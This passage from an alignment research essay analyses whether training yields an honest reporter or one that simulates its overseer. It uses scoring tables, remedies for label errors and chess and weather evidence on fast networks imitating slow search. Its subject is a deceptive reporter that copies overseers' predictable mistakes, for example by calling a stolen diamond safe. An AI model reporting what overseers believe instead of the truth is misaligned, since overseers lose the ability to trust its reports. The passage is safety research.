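Another reader objected to approximate prediction itself. Exact predictions of a very long deliberation may be computationally infeasible, and it is hard to define a valid approximation without already having another way to specify goals. For example, a prediction might match the deliberation's conclusions about almost everything but get one important moral question wrong. Whether that counts as a good approximation depends on how much the question matters, which is something the deliberation was supposed to determine. Distillation avoids part of this difficulty because developers can compare some predictions with real verdicts, which they can't do for a process that nobody ever runs.

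Christiano replied that the AI could treat the output as an unknown quantity and choose the action with the highest expected value. The AI would then not need a separate definition of a good approximation, but it would need sensible probabilities for the result of a calculation it could not finish.

### Predicting a computation before it finishes

Standard probability theory doesn't provide those probabilities. A program's output follows logically from its code and input, and an ideal Bayesian reasoner has to be certain of every logical consequence, including whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) developed a theory of how a reasoner can assign probabilities to such facts before proving them, and improve those probabilities over time.

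Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. A slow deductive process proves new theorems each day, and traders buy and sell shares at that day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its potential profits grow without limit while its potential losses stay bounded. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such prices.

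One consequence is that if a program can write down a sequence of provable statements *φ*₁, *φ*₂, *φ*₃ and so on in polynomial time, the price of *φ*ₙ on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, however long the statement takes to prove. Otherwise, for some fixed amount *ε* > 0, the price would be more than *ε* below $1 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the proof, collect a profit of at least *ε*, and repeat this indefinitely.

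For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes 2ⁿ days to run on input *n*, so input 50 would take about 10¹⁵ days. A logical inductor eventually learns the pattern, and from then on it is confident by day *n* that the output for input *n* will be 0, 1 or 2. If the program were slower, the prediction would come even longer before the output.

The same reasoning applies when the overseer is a program. Suppose some polynomial-time rule always gives the same verdict as the overseer. For each question, the statement that the two agree can be proved, at least by running the overseer to the end. A logical inductor will therefore learn to assign these statements high probability long before the overseer finishes, and making the overseer slower won't prevent this.

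But the theorem applies only if such a rule exists. As a contrasting example, Garrabrant and colleagues use the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. If there is no efficient way to predict these digits, a logical inductor learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7 until it can find out more. If an overseer's verdicts on hard questions were just as unpredictable by any fast method, a logical inductor would learn only how often each verdict occurred. The case for expensive overseers depends on hard verdicts being roughly as unpredictable for any reporter that doesn't use the truth.

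The theory also gives no useful limit on how long learning takes. For any margin of error, the predictions for a suitable sequence eventually stay within it, but this can take arbitrarily long. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can bound how long a logical inductor takes to become confident in each provable statement. Such a bound would let a computer decide which statements are provable, which is impossible for theories that can describe arbitrary computations.

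Their algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and they compare it to idealised theories of prediction rather than to working software. The method would still work with a narrower class of traders, such as those limited to linear time, although the prices would lose some of their guarantees. A reporter has fixed compute and a finite number of labels. Even if some rule can predict the overseer with little compute, developers can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular network will find that rule with a few thousand examples.

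## The case that overseer accuracy matters more than expense

If an overseer answers 99% of the training questions correctly, a reporter that gives the true answers matches about 99% of the labels, whether each label took a minute or a year to produce. Predicting the verdict this way takes little computation if the predictor has already worked out what happened. On this view, whether a reporter learns to answer honestly or to simulate the overseer depends mainly on how often the overseer is wrong and whether its mistakes follow a pattern that the reporter can learn.

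The argument is an inference from what Christiano and colleagues write about labelling errors. They reason that a training method that favours the honest reporter when every label is right will still favour it when a small enough share of the labels are wrong. They call that share the "margin of error", and think it is hard to predict whether imperfect labels will be a serious obstacle without knowing its size. They don't compare an overseer's accuracy with its expense, but a speed penalty makes the comparison fairly simple.

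### Scoring the reporters

Suppose a reporter disagrees with the labels on a share *e* of the training questions and spends an amount of computation *c* on each answer. Its score is *e* + *λc*, and training favours the lowest score. An honest reporter therefore beats a rival with disagreement *e*′ and cost *c*′ when

*e* + *λc* < *e*′ + *λc*′.

*λ* has to be above (*e* − *e*′)/(*c*′ − *c*) against a rival that uses more computation, and below (*e*′ − *e*)/(*c* − *c*′) against one that uses less.

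The table uses invented numbers to compare four reporters. The honest reporter with learned corrections starts from the true answer, then changes it wherever it has learned that the overseer is predictably wrong. These corrections bring its answers closer to the labels but further from the truth.

| Reporter | Disagreement with labels | Cost per answer | Score at *λ* = 0.0001 | Score at *λ* = 0.0012 | Score at *λ* = 0.01 |
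|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | 0% | 100,000 | 10 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Shortcut simulator | 3% | 5 | 0.0305 | 0.0360 | 0.080 |
| Honest reporter | 1% | 20 | 0.0120 | 0.0340 | 0.210 |
| Honest reporter with learned corrections | 0.4% | 26 | 0.0066 | 0.0352 | 0.264 |

The plain honest reporter scores best only in the narrow range of *λ* between 0.001 and about 0.0013, which includes *λ* = 0.0012. Corrections remove 0.6 percentage points of disagreement for 6 extra units of computation, so they improve the score until *λ* reaches 0.006/6, or 0.001. The shortcut simulator uses 15 fewer units than the plain honest reporter and adds 2 percentage points of disagreement, so it scores better once *λ* passes 0.02/15, or about 0.0013.

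Exact simulation wins only when *λ* is below about 0.00000004. Making the overseer ten times as expensive would lower that limit to 0.000000004 without changing the other three reporters' scores. Even making it a thousand times cheaper would not change the honest reporter's range. At *λ* = 0.001, an exact simulator that cost 100 units would score 0.1, which is worse than plain honesty's 0.03. It would have to cost less than 30 units to win anywhere in the honest reporter's range.

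Accuracy has a much larger effect. Suppose a better overseer cuts the disagreement to 0.2% for the plain honest reporter and 0.1% for the one with corrections, while the shortcut simulator stays at 3%. The plain honest reporter then wins for *λ* between about 0.00017 and 0.0019. The top of this range is eleven times the bottom, whereas before it was only a third higher. A wide range is useful because developers can't measure an honest reporter until they have found one, so they must choose *λ* without knowing the numbers in the table.

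The range also narrows if shortcuts need less computation. Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, and that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. If reuse cut the shortcut simulator's computation from 5 units to zero, the upper limit in the original example would fall to 0.001 and the range would disappear. With the more accurate overseer, the range would still run from 0.00017 to 0.0014. But a predictor may gain little from modelling a panel that starts deliberating only after the video ends, so reuse probably helps more with quick verdicts than with slow ones.

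All of this assumes the overseer is right on at least 99% of the training questions. The human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* were wrong on about a third of the questions, even with the best method of combining their judgments. Any rule that took similar computation and matched more than two-thirds of their verdicts would beat an honest reporter. How closely human verdicts follow the truth has to be measured, and it surely varies with the questions.

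### Mistakes that a reporter can learn

Suppose overseers nearly always mistake a glass replica for the diamond when the vault's lighting is warm. A reporter that adjusts for this mistake can match their verdict by looking up two facts in the predictor's state, that a replica is on the pedestal and that the lighting is warm, and answering "safe". It does not have to simulate the overseers' reasoning or represent why they make the mistake. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives predictable errors like this as one reason training on questions people can answer reliably may not produce an honest system.

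For yes-or-no answers, a correction for the overseer's errors lowers disagreement with the labels only if the overseer is wrong more than half the time in the cases the correction covers. If overseers mistook the replica for the diamond 30% of the time, the true answer would still match 70% of the labels. But if the reporter gives probabilities and training rewards accurate ones, even a 30% error rate makes its answers less truthful. It scores best by giving a 70% chance that the diamond is gone, which is the probability of the overseer's verdict, even when the predictor's state leaves no doubt that the diamond is gone.

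Mistakes without a pattern do much less damage. Suppose a share *ρ* of yes-or-no labels flip at random. A reporter that used to disagree with a share *e* of the labels now disagrees with

*ρ* + (1 − 2*ρ*)*e*.

With *ρ* at 5%, the shortcut simulator's disagreement rises from 3% to 7.7%, the plain honest reporter's from 1% to 5.9%, and the corrected reporter's from 0.4% to 5.36%. Each rate rises by about five points, and the gaps between them shrink by a tenth. The plain honest reporter now wins for *λ* between 0.0009 and 0.0012, so the range has hardly moved, although the overseer makes several times as many mistakes.

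An overseer's overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. Suppose nine people each make independent mistakes on 10% of questions and share a misconception that makes them all wrong on another 1%. A majority vote cuts the independent mistakes to about 0.09% but leaves the shared ones at 1%. The panel makes about a tenth as many mistakes as any one member, but over nine-tenths of those that remain follow a pattern, and those are the mistakes that make corrections worthwhile. An amplification tree whose assistants are all copies of one model could have the same problem. Extra work protects honesty only if it removes shared misconceptions, perhaps by bringing in evidence or expertise that the other participants lack.

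A reporter that mixes honesty with imitation would be a natural result of training. When the Alignment Research Center considered proposals to compress the predictor's state, it expected the best compressor in practice to do something like honest translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. Nobody has shown that a speed penalty would give the same result, but it would create a similar incentive to use each method where it achieves the most for the computation required.

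The harm from such a reporter depends on how its corrections generalise. If it has learned only the replica mistake, it will still report a theft when a photograph covers the lens, but the vault's search procedure will tend to find plans that put a replica under warm lighting. If it has learned the broader correction of answering "safe" whenever a theft leaves no visible trace, it will also miss the theft hidden by the photograph, and it will behave like an overseer simulator on the questions developers most need it to answer. Both corrections might match the training labels equally well.

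### Yudkowsky's objection

Some researchers think that imperfect labels are the main obstacle to training an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes an AI that has to learn what a strawberry is. One person puts objects in front of a camera, and a second person, "User2", presses a button on seeing a strawberry. Every label therefore depends on User2's eyes, beliefs and hand as well as on the object. If User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on display, a classifier that takes account of the slip will predict the label better than one that considers only whether the object is a strawberry. Yudkowsky concludes that the best possible classifier of the labels "will always pass through User2".

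*AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal, applies the argument to human feedback in general. It describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best explanation of their answers has to include the errors. A system that learned this explanation perfectly would predict high ratings in cases where people make mistakes, and would aim for those ratings. According to *AGI Ruin*, maximising such ratings perfectly would kill the people who give them.

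If "best" means matching the most labels, Yudkowsky is right. In the table, exact simulation matches every label, and corrections improve on plain honesty. A speed penalty alters what training favours, because modelling User2 has to remove more disagreement than it adds in computation. This rules out simulating User2's whole mind for the sake of a few odd labels. But a compactly describable error may take very little computation to imitate. If a correction costs *k* units and removes a share *p* of the disagreement, plain honesty keeps its lead only while

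*p* < *λk*.

With *λ* at 0.001, a correction that takes 6 units has to remove at least 0.6 percentage points of disagreement to be worthwhile, but one that takes 1 unit has to remove only 0.1. The penalty is therefore weakest against the simple, regular mistakes that *AGI Ruin* describes. Making the overseer more expensive does not strengthen the penalty, because *k* counts the units the correction takes, which have little to do with the overseer.

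Christiano and colleagues think Yudkowsky is tentatively optimistic about handling the problem in present-day machine learning but expects trouble from sufficiently powerful AI. They allow that "best possible" might mean the simplest classifier, or the one that would do best if developers kept adding training data. On any of these readings, they think it makes sense to work first on getting training to favour honesty when the labels are perfect.

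### Reducing errors in the labels

One reason for that order of work is that Christiano and colleagues see many promising ways to remove or tolerate label errors. Another is that training on perfect labels might still produce a simulator. In that case, developers will have to change the training method anyway, and until they do, they may not know what kind of data they need.

The accuracy in question is sometimes extreme. Getting a billion examples without a single mistake requires an error rate of around one in a billion. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, any rate well below one in 10,000 would do. Such strict targets make sense when training favors honesty by a fixed amount, as it does with a preference for short descriptions, because a larger dataset contains more errors to outweigh that preference. But a speed penalty applies to every answer, so its total grows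 with the dataset. In the example with *λ* at 0.0012, training still favors plain honesty over the 6-unit correction as long as the correction removes less than 0.72 percentage points of disagreement, regardless of the number of questions.

Needing fewer examples isn't a complete answer either. Christiano and colleagues warn that methods for making learning more efficient must not themselves favour simulation, which sharing parameters with the predictor might do. They also suspect that the honest reporter will need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where it is complex compared with the predictor.

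A reader of *A naive alignment strategy* observed that a question usually has many correct answers in different words, and that predicting which words a person will choose takes a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. If training penalises every difference from the label, a simulator gains an advantage even when the person has made no mistake. As a first remedy, Christiano and colleagues suggest generating an alternative for each answer and giving the answer a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. If the data are close enough to perfect, an honest answer will never be clearly worse than an alternative.

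This works badly for probabilities, because a reporter that gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room isn't obviously wrong if it stays. Christiano and colleagues avoid the difficulty by having the reporter answer questions about one possible world, which the predictor picks at random from those it considers likely. The diamond either is or isn't in the room in that world, so the reporter doesn't need to hedge. The remedy is most useful for long answers and less useful for one-word verdicts, which leave little room for differences of wording. It also doesn't help when a person is confident and wrong, because the true answer then looks clearly worse than the false one.

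Their second remedy targets confident mistakes by training an AI critic to point out ways a person's answer might be wrong. The critic may often leave the person too unsure to judge, which is acceptable as long as the person remains confident about enough questions after hearing the objections. This job should be relatively easy for an AI that can predict both events and what people will believe about them, because it can identify where the two differ.

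Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything. They hope that training the critic through debate or amplification would prevent this. The remedy therefore relies on another AI being trustworthy, and it also requires people to recognise a good objection.

The third remedy is to recheck surprising examples. Checking a billion labels with extreme care would cost too much, but if training already favours honesty, a few bad labels may be enough to make it favour simulation instead. Those labels would have an unusually large effect on how the reporter answers questions where honesty and simulation give different answers. Developers could search for them with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changed a model's behaviour, and then relabel them carefully or discard them. This requires knowing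 some situations in which the two kinds of reporter would disagree. The method also works better for isolated mistakes than for a misconception that affects thousands of labels, because no single one of those labels would stand out.

### When appearances and truth agree

The main objection to relying on accuracy is that overseers are most accurate on questions where nothing is hidden. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog post for general readers, explains that if the training answers contain no mistakes, training does not favor telling the truth over repeating what the questioner believes. A speed penalty favors whichever takes less computation, which may well be a shortcut.

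Suppose there are 1,000 training questions and a shortcut simulator that judges only by appearances. In 960 of them, appearances match the truth and the overseer answers correctly. In the other 40, appearances are misleading. The overseer answers 30 of these correctly and is misled on the other 10. The shortcut simulator therefore disagrees with the overseer's labels on 30 questions, which is the 3% in the table, and the honest reporter disagrees on 10, which is the 1%.

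The honest reporter beats this shortcut when

*u* − *f* > *λ*(*c* − *c*′),

where *u* is the share of questions on which the overseer sees through misleading appearances, *f* is the share on which it falls for them, and *c* and *c*′ are the costs of honesty and of the shortcut. The 960 straightforward questions contribute nothing to the left-hand side.

Developers can raise the overseer's accuracy in two ways, with opposite effects. If the overseer improves enough to judge 38 of the 40 misleading questions correctly, the honest reporter's disagreement falls to 0.2% and the shortcut's rises to 3.8%. The honest reporter then scores better than the shortcut for any *λ* up to 0.0024. If developers drop all 40 misleading questions because the overseer isn't sure about them, every remaining label is right, but both reporters match all of them. The shortcut then scores better at any positive *λ*,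 because it uses 5 units and the honest reporter uses 20.

Dropping only some of them can be even worse. Suppose a critic makes the overseer unsure about the 30 questions it would have answered correctly, so those are dropped, but the overseer remains confident about the 10 it gets wrong. The shortcut simulator now matches all 970 remaining labels, while the honest reporter disagrees with about 1% of them. The simulator therefore scores better even with no speed penalty. The overseer's accuracy is still about 99%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would see almost no change.

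So a critic has to help the overseer reach a confident and correct verdict on questions where appearances mislead, not just create doubt. The shortcut must also be unable to learn the same clues easily. Meeting both requirements depends largely on the choice of training questions.

An expensive overseer can be useful because a longer investigation may uncover what a quick look would miss, but the benefit depends on where the overseer spends the effort. In the example, a month of deliberation on each of the 960 straightforward questions would change no labels. If the same effort corrected the 10 verdicts the overseer gets wrong, the honest reporter would match every label and the shortcut would miss 4%. The honest reporter would then beat the shortcut for *λ* up to about 0.0027, twice the original limit.

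## How closely fast networks reproduce slow search in chess

The examples so far have assumed values for how often a shortcut simulator disagrees with the overseer and how much computation it uses. Researchers have measured both in chess. A chess engine judges a position by searching through possible moves, the replies to those moves, and so on. A neural network can learn to predict the engine's judgment without searching.

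### Turning search into labels

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a public dataset called ChessBench for this purpose. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. For every legal move in each position, they ran the engine Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds and recorded its estimate of the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels. Evaluating the moves one at a time would have taken about 8,864 days.

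They then trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the labels. The network takes a position and one candidate move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of winning chance between 0% and 100%. To play a game, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected winning chance, without working through the opponent's replies. Here Stockfish is the overseer, its estimate is the verdict, and the network is a fully amortized model of Stockfish.

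### Playing strength with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues compared their networks with Stockfish and two engines trained by self-play, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. AlphaZero and Leela each use a network with a policy output, which ranks the moves, and a value output, which predicts the result. Without search, a program can play the move that the policy ranks first, or apply the value output to the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best predicted result. With search, AlphaZero and Leela each ran 400 simulations per move.

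The ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as many points as the opponent. A network solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| ChessBench network, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
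| ChessBench network, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

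The largest ChessBench network solves nearly as many puzzles as Stockfish, but its rating is 412 points lower, so it should score about 9% in games between them. A game lasts dozens of moves, and one serious mistake can lose it.

Against people on Lichess, the same network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest the gap may arise because people resign lost positions that programs would play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them in slow games.

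Search adds 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. This supports part of the case for overseers that use a lot of compute, because it shows that an overseer combining the current network with search can stay well ahead of the network alone. Leela's training resembles iterated distillation and amplification, because the network learns to predict the results of searches guided by an earlier network. Better networks also improve the search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found that a new network design added more than 100 points to the full Leela engine.

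But the same design greatly reduced the computation needed to predict the search. It represents each of the 64 squares separately and adapts to the ways pieces move. Monroe and colleagues trained a 191-million-parameter version on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. Without search, it reached a rating of 2374 with 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, while the largest ChessBench network needed 427 billion to reach 2299. The better design therefore cut the computation by a factor of 56 and played slightly better, so estimates of how much computation a shortcut needs may soon be too high if they are based on today's networks.

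### Memory, size and the engine's thinking time

The ChessBench networks could not have achieved their results by memorizing positions. Only 1.33% of the puzzles start from a position in the training data, so perfect recall would help with about 133 of the 10,000 puzzles, while the largest network solved about 9,540. The overlap is 14.7% for positions from ordinary games, but most of those shared positions come from the first few moves, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before.

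Larger networks did better, although the gain from 136 million to 270 million parameters was small. When Ruoss and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and increased the number of layers from 2 to 16, the share of puzzles solved rose from 54.7% to 81.3%, but going to 32 layers brought no further gain. Since each layer can build on the results of the one before, this suggests that predicting the search's result takes a certain number of steps in sequence, though not necessarily as many as the search itself.

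In one of their smaller experiments, giving the overseer, Stockfish, ten times as long per move did not make its choices any harder to predict. They labelled the moves from a million games four times, with Stockfish taking 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 seconds per move, and trained a 9-million-parameter network on each set. Each network was then compared with the version of Stockfish that had labelled its training moves, and they chose the same best move 62.2%, 62.5%, 62.6% and 63.0% of the time, respectively.

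Half a second is still a short search, and a longer one would probably choose the same move in most positions. An average over ordinary positions could also hide a growing gap in the few where extra time changes the answer. Still, this is a direct test of whether more computation alone makes a verdict hard to predict, and over this range it did not.

The content of the labels made more difference. Ruoss and colleagues trained three networks on 40 million labels each. Two learned to estimate winning chances, and the third learned only to predict Stockfish's best move. The third finished about 250 points behind the other two. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the information that the best move alone leaves out. A verdict of only "safe" or "unsafe" would contain even less information, so a simulator might need more examples to learn from an overseer that gives only such verdicts.

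### Accuracy by depth of search

The clearest evidence about where fast networks fail comes from forced mates. In a mate in three, for example, the player to move can checkmate on their third move whatever the opponent does. Longer mates usually require a deeper search. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4, the Leela network that Monroe and colleagues had rated at 2374, on 20,000 puzzles each for mates in one, two, three and four, and on 4,465 mates in five. At every turn, the network had to choose a move that kept the forced mate.

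| Length of mate | Puzzles solved without search | Rough accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

A longer puzzle also gives the network more chances to make a mistake, and the last column roughly corrects for this. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If that remaining puzzle is about as hard as a separate mate in four, dividing the accuracy on mates in five (58.0%) by the accuracy on mates in four (77.2%) gives the accuracy on the first move alone. First-move accuracy still falls from almost 100% to about 75% as the puzzles get longer, so the number of moves explains only part of the decline.

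In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the same network on other samples and found a similar decline, from 99.6% on mates in one to 77.6% on mates in four. The network solved 70.7% of their mates in five, so the exact figure for the longest puzzles depends on the sample.

BT4's average score across all puzzles hides how much worse it does on hard ones. It solved 93.9% of a random sample of 100,000 Lichess puzzles, but only 60.0% of those rated 2400 or higher. A puzzle's rating reflects how often people fail it. The network looks better still when single moves are counted instead of whole puzzles, since it chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the random sample's 231,739 positions, or about 3%.

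From these numbers, we can roughly estimate how many hard questions a training set would need to put a shortcut at a disadvantage. Suppose a shortcut simulator were as accurate as BT4, and every training question were either as easy for it as a mate in one or as hard as a mate in five. Its answers would differ from 3% of the labels, as the shortcut's did in the earlier table of reporters, if about 7% of the questions were hard. If only 1% were hard, its answers would differ from fewer than 0.5% of the labels.

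In 71% of the positions where BT4 chose the wrong move, it ranked the right one second. A semi-amortized simulator might correct many of these errors by checking only its top two candidates, which would take far less computation than a full search.

Miłosz and colleagues also found that agreement on a fixed set of questions can improve while performance in use gets worse. They trained a copy of BT4 directly on puzzle solutions, excluding the test puzzles. It solved 96.8% of these, up from 93.9%, but its rating in full games fell by 258 points. It had learned little from the puzzles about the positions its own play led to. Developers who use a reporter to choose plans face a similar risk, because the search for plans can lead to scenarios unlike those in the training set.

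### What the networks compute

These networks use more than surface features. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies an earlier Leela network in which other researchers had found signs of look-ahead. When the network solves a tactical puzzle, its internal state contains information about later moves in the solution, and interfering with that information makes the network less likely to choose the right first move. So a fast network may carry out a small part of the slow search and estimate the rest.

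Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzle positions, it would have chosen the correct move had it stopped at a middle layer, but its final choice was a different move. About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the final choice was usually a quieter move. The look-ahead still worked in these positions. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal state to counteract its late shift towards safe moves, it chose the correct move in 71.7% of them.

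Leela's search would have put almost all of its weight on the correct move, so the training labels did not cause these errors. The network's preference for safe play probably helped in most training positions but hurt in these rare ones. A learned heuristic can therefore override a correct result that the network has already computed.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in BT4. White could checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When they removed a white pawn that seemed irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They attribute the original error to the network giving too much weight to defence. Even a very short search would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

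### Unfamiliar positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how well this kind of prediction carries over to positions unlike any in training. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on Stockfish's best moves from ChessBench, excluding every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on same-coloured squares. Such positions can arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece.

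On ordinary test positions, the network matched Stockfish's first choice 56.3% of the time. On the kinds of position that had been removed, it matched only about 30%, although at least 97% of its moves were legal. On invented extreme boards, with as many as 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's. The network's ability to make legal moves was much more robust than its ability to choose good ones.

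Unfamiliarity alone did not always reduce agreement with Stockfish by much. On puzzles with unusual sets of pieces and one clearly best move, agreement was 67.7%, compared with 70.5% on familiar puzzles. Positions in which several moves are about equally good may explain part of the larger drop elsewhere.

Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces, gave mixed results too. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network of Mészáros and colleagues came third of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. On Lichess, it was rated almost the same at both, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because people also depend on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so the shuffled start handicaps them as well. The smallest ChessBench network was much worse at Chess960, with a rating of 1539 against programs, compared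 with 2054 at standard chess.

Failures like these would not protect developers from an overseer simulator, because training can still favor a shortcut that fails on unusual plans. Once in use, the simulator would stop predicting the overseer accurately, but that would not make its answers true.

### Weather forecasts and rare extremes

Weather forecasting offers a similar comparison outside games. Conventional models solve physical equations for the atmosphere in many small steps. AI models trained on records of past weather produce a forecast with a small fraction of the computation.

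They now do very well on average and in some dangerous weather. According to 商傳媒's news report *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a team at the University at Albany tested Google's WeatherNext Cyclone on 385 tropical cyclones from June 2022 to May 2026. It forecast their tracks and strength better than the US government's current hurricane model at every range from one to five days. It also predicted sudden strengthening at least as reliably as existing tools, with fewer false alarms. But it tended to underestimate how strong a storm could become, and its probability ranges were too narrow.

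Researchers disagree about how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with the main high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The test covered thousands of record hot, cold and windy events, according to *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). The AI models did better in typical conditions, but the physics model did better on record-breaking events. Fast chess networks show a similar pattern, with high average accuracy and errors concentrated in rare cases.

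*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for heat over land. It compared a set of physics-based forecasts with AI models that give probabilities instead of a single forecast. The AI models did better even on record heat and missed far fewer of the records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines why such studies conflict and finds that test design affects which model comes out ahead.

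So a fast model does not have to fail on rare extremes, and developers can also train it specifically for them. KIT (2026), a German university involved in the study of weather records, proposes adding simulated extreme events to the training data as one remedy. A physics model can produce as many of these as computing time allows. But the weather evidence is less direct than the chess evidence, because these AI models learn to predict the weather itself instead of another model's verdict on it.

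### Where the comparison with overseers breaks down

Chess has exact rules, and the board shows nearly everything that matters. An overseer who investigates a plan for the SmartVault may have to decide what to examine, interpret ambiguous evidence and change their mind about what counts as tampering. ChessBench does not test whether a network can predict the result of such an investigation.

The number of labels differs even more. ChessBench took 8,864 days of engine time, or about 213,000 hours. The same time would produce about 5,300 labels at 40 hours per verdict, or about 115 at the 1,850 hours of work that the five-round amplification tree needs. The smallest training set that Ruoss and colleagues tried had 17 million labels, and networks with 7 million or more parameters already overfitted it, learning details that did not help with new examples. The problem disappeared with ten times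 as much data. Chess therefore shows that a fast network can predict a slow process when labels are plentiful, but not that it could learn to do so from a few thousand.

However, the ChessBench networks learned everything about chess from their labels, whereas a reporter simulating the overseer can draw on a predictor that already models people and the world. A few thousand verdicts might be enough to adapt that knowledge, much as language models can answer many new questions without written reasoning.

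Chess results also don't show whether a network would learn an overseer's mistakes, because Stockfish is so accurate that predicting its verdict and finding the best move are nearly the same task. A network that agreed with Stockfish on 95% of puzzles could be an honest reporter, which gives the best move it can find, or an overseer simulator, which predicts Stockfish's verdict even when that verdict is wrong.

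In a few positions, predicting the slow search's verdict and predicting the game's result require different answers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela, playing against Stockfish, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still gave a score that corresponds to an almost certain win. A fast network trained on the results of Leela's games rather than Stockfish's estimates gave a 76% chance of a draw, and the game was drawn. If Stockfish had supplied the labels, training would have penalized the network for correctly favoring a draw.

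## How much reasoning language models can do in a single quick answer

The chess networks began training with no knowledge of the game, but a reporter built on a large language model would begin with a lot of knowledge about people, machines and plans. It might answer many hard questions immediately. A shortcut simulator is a greater threat if one quick answer can replace a lot of deliberation.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the model runs the text so far through its layers, which is called a forward pass. Recent models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each step becomes input for the next. Without a chain of thought, the model has to do all its reasoning inside its layers.

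Most experiments of this kind measure how well a model solves problems when it answers immediately. Predicting a slow judge's verdict on a problem is a different task, and the correct prediction matches the correct solution only when the judge is right.

### Measuring quick answers in human minutes

The largest experiment is *Think Fast* (June 2026), which Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and hiding messages in text. Each benchmark had its own prompt with an instruction to answer immediately, and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning first. The main estimates use only benchmarks with short answers, because a model that writes a long program can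 reason in the code comments.

The researchers estimated each question's difficulty in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. They had recorded times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and asked the model Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest from examples. The second was the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model that reasons in writing, used in any successful attempt out of eight. The researchers dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

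They then fitted a curve to each model's results. If a question takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

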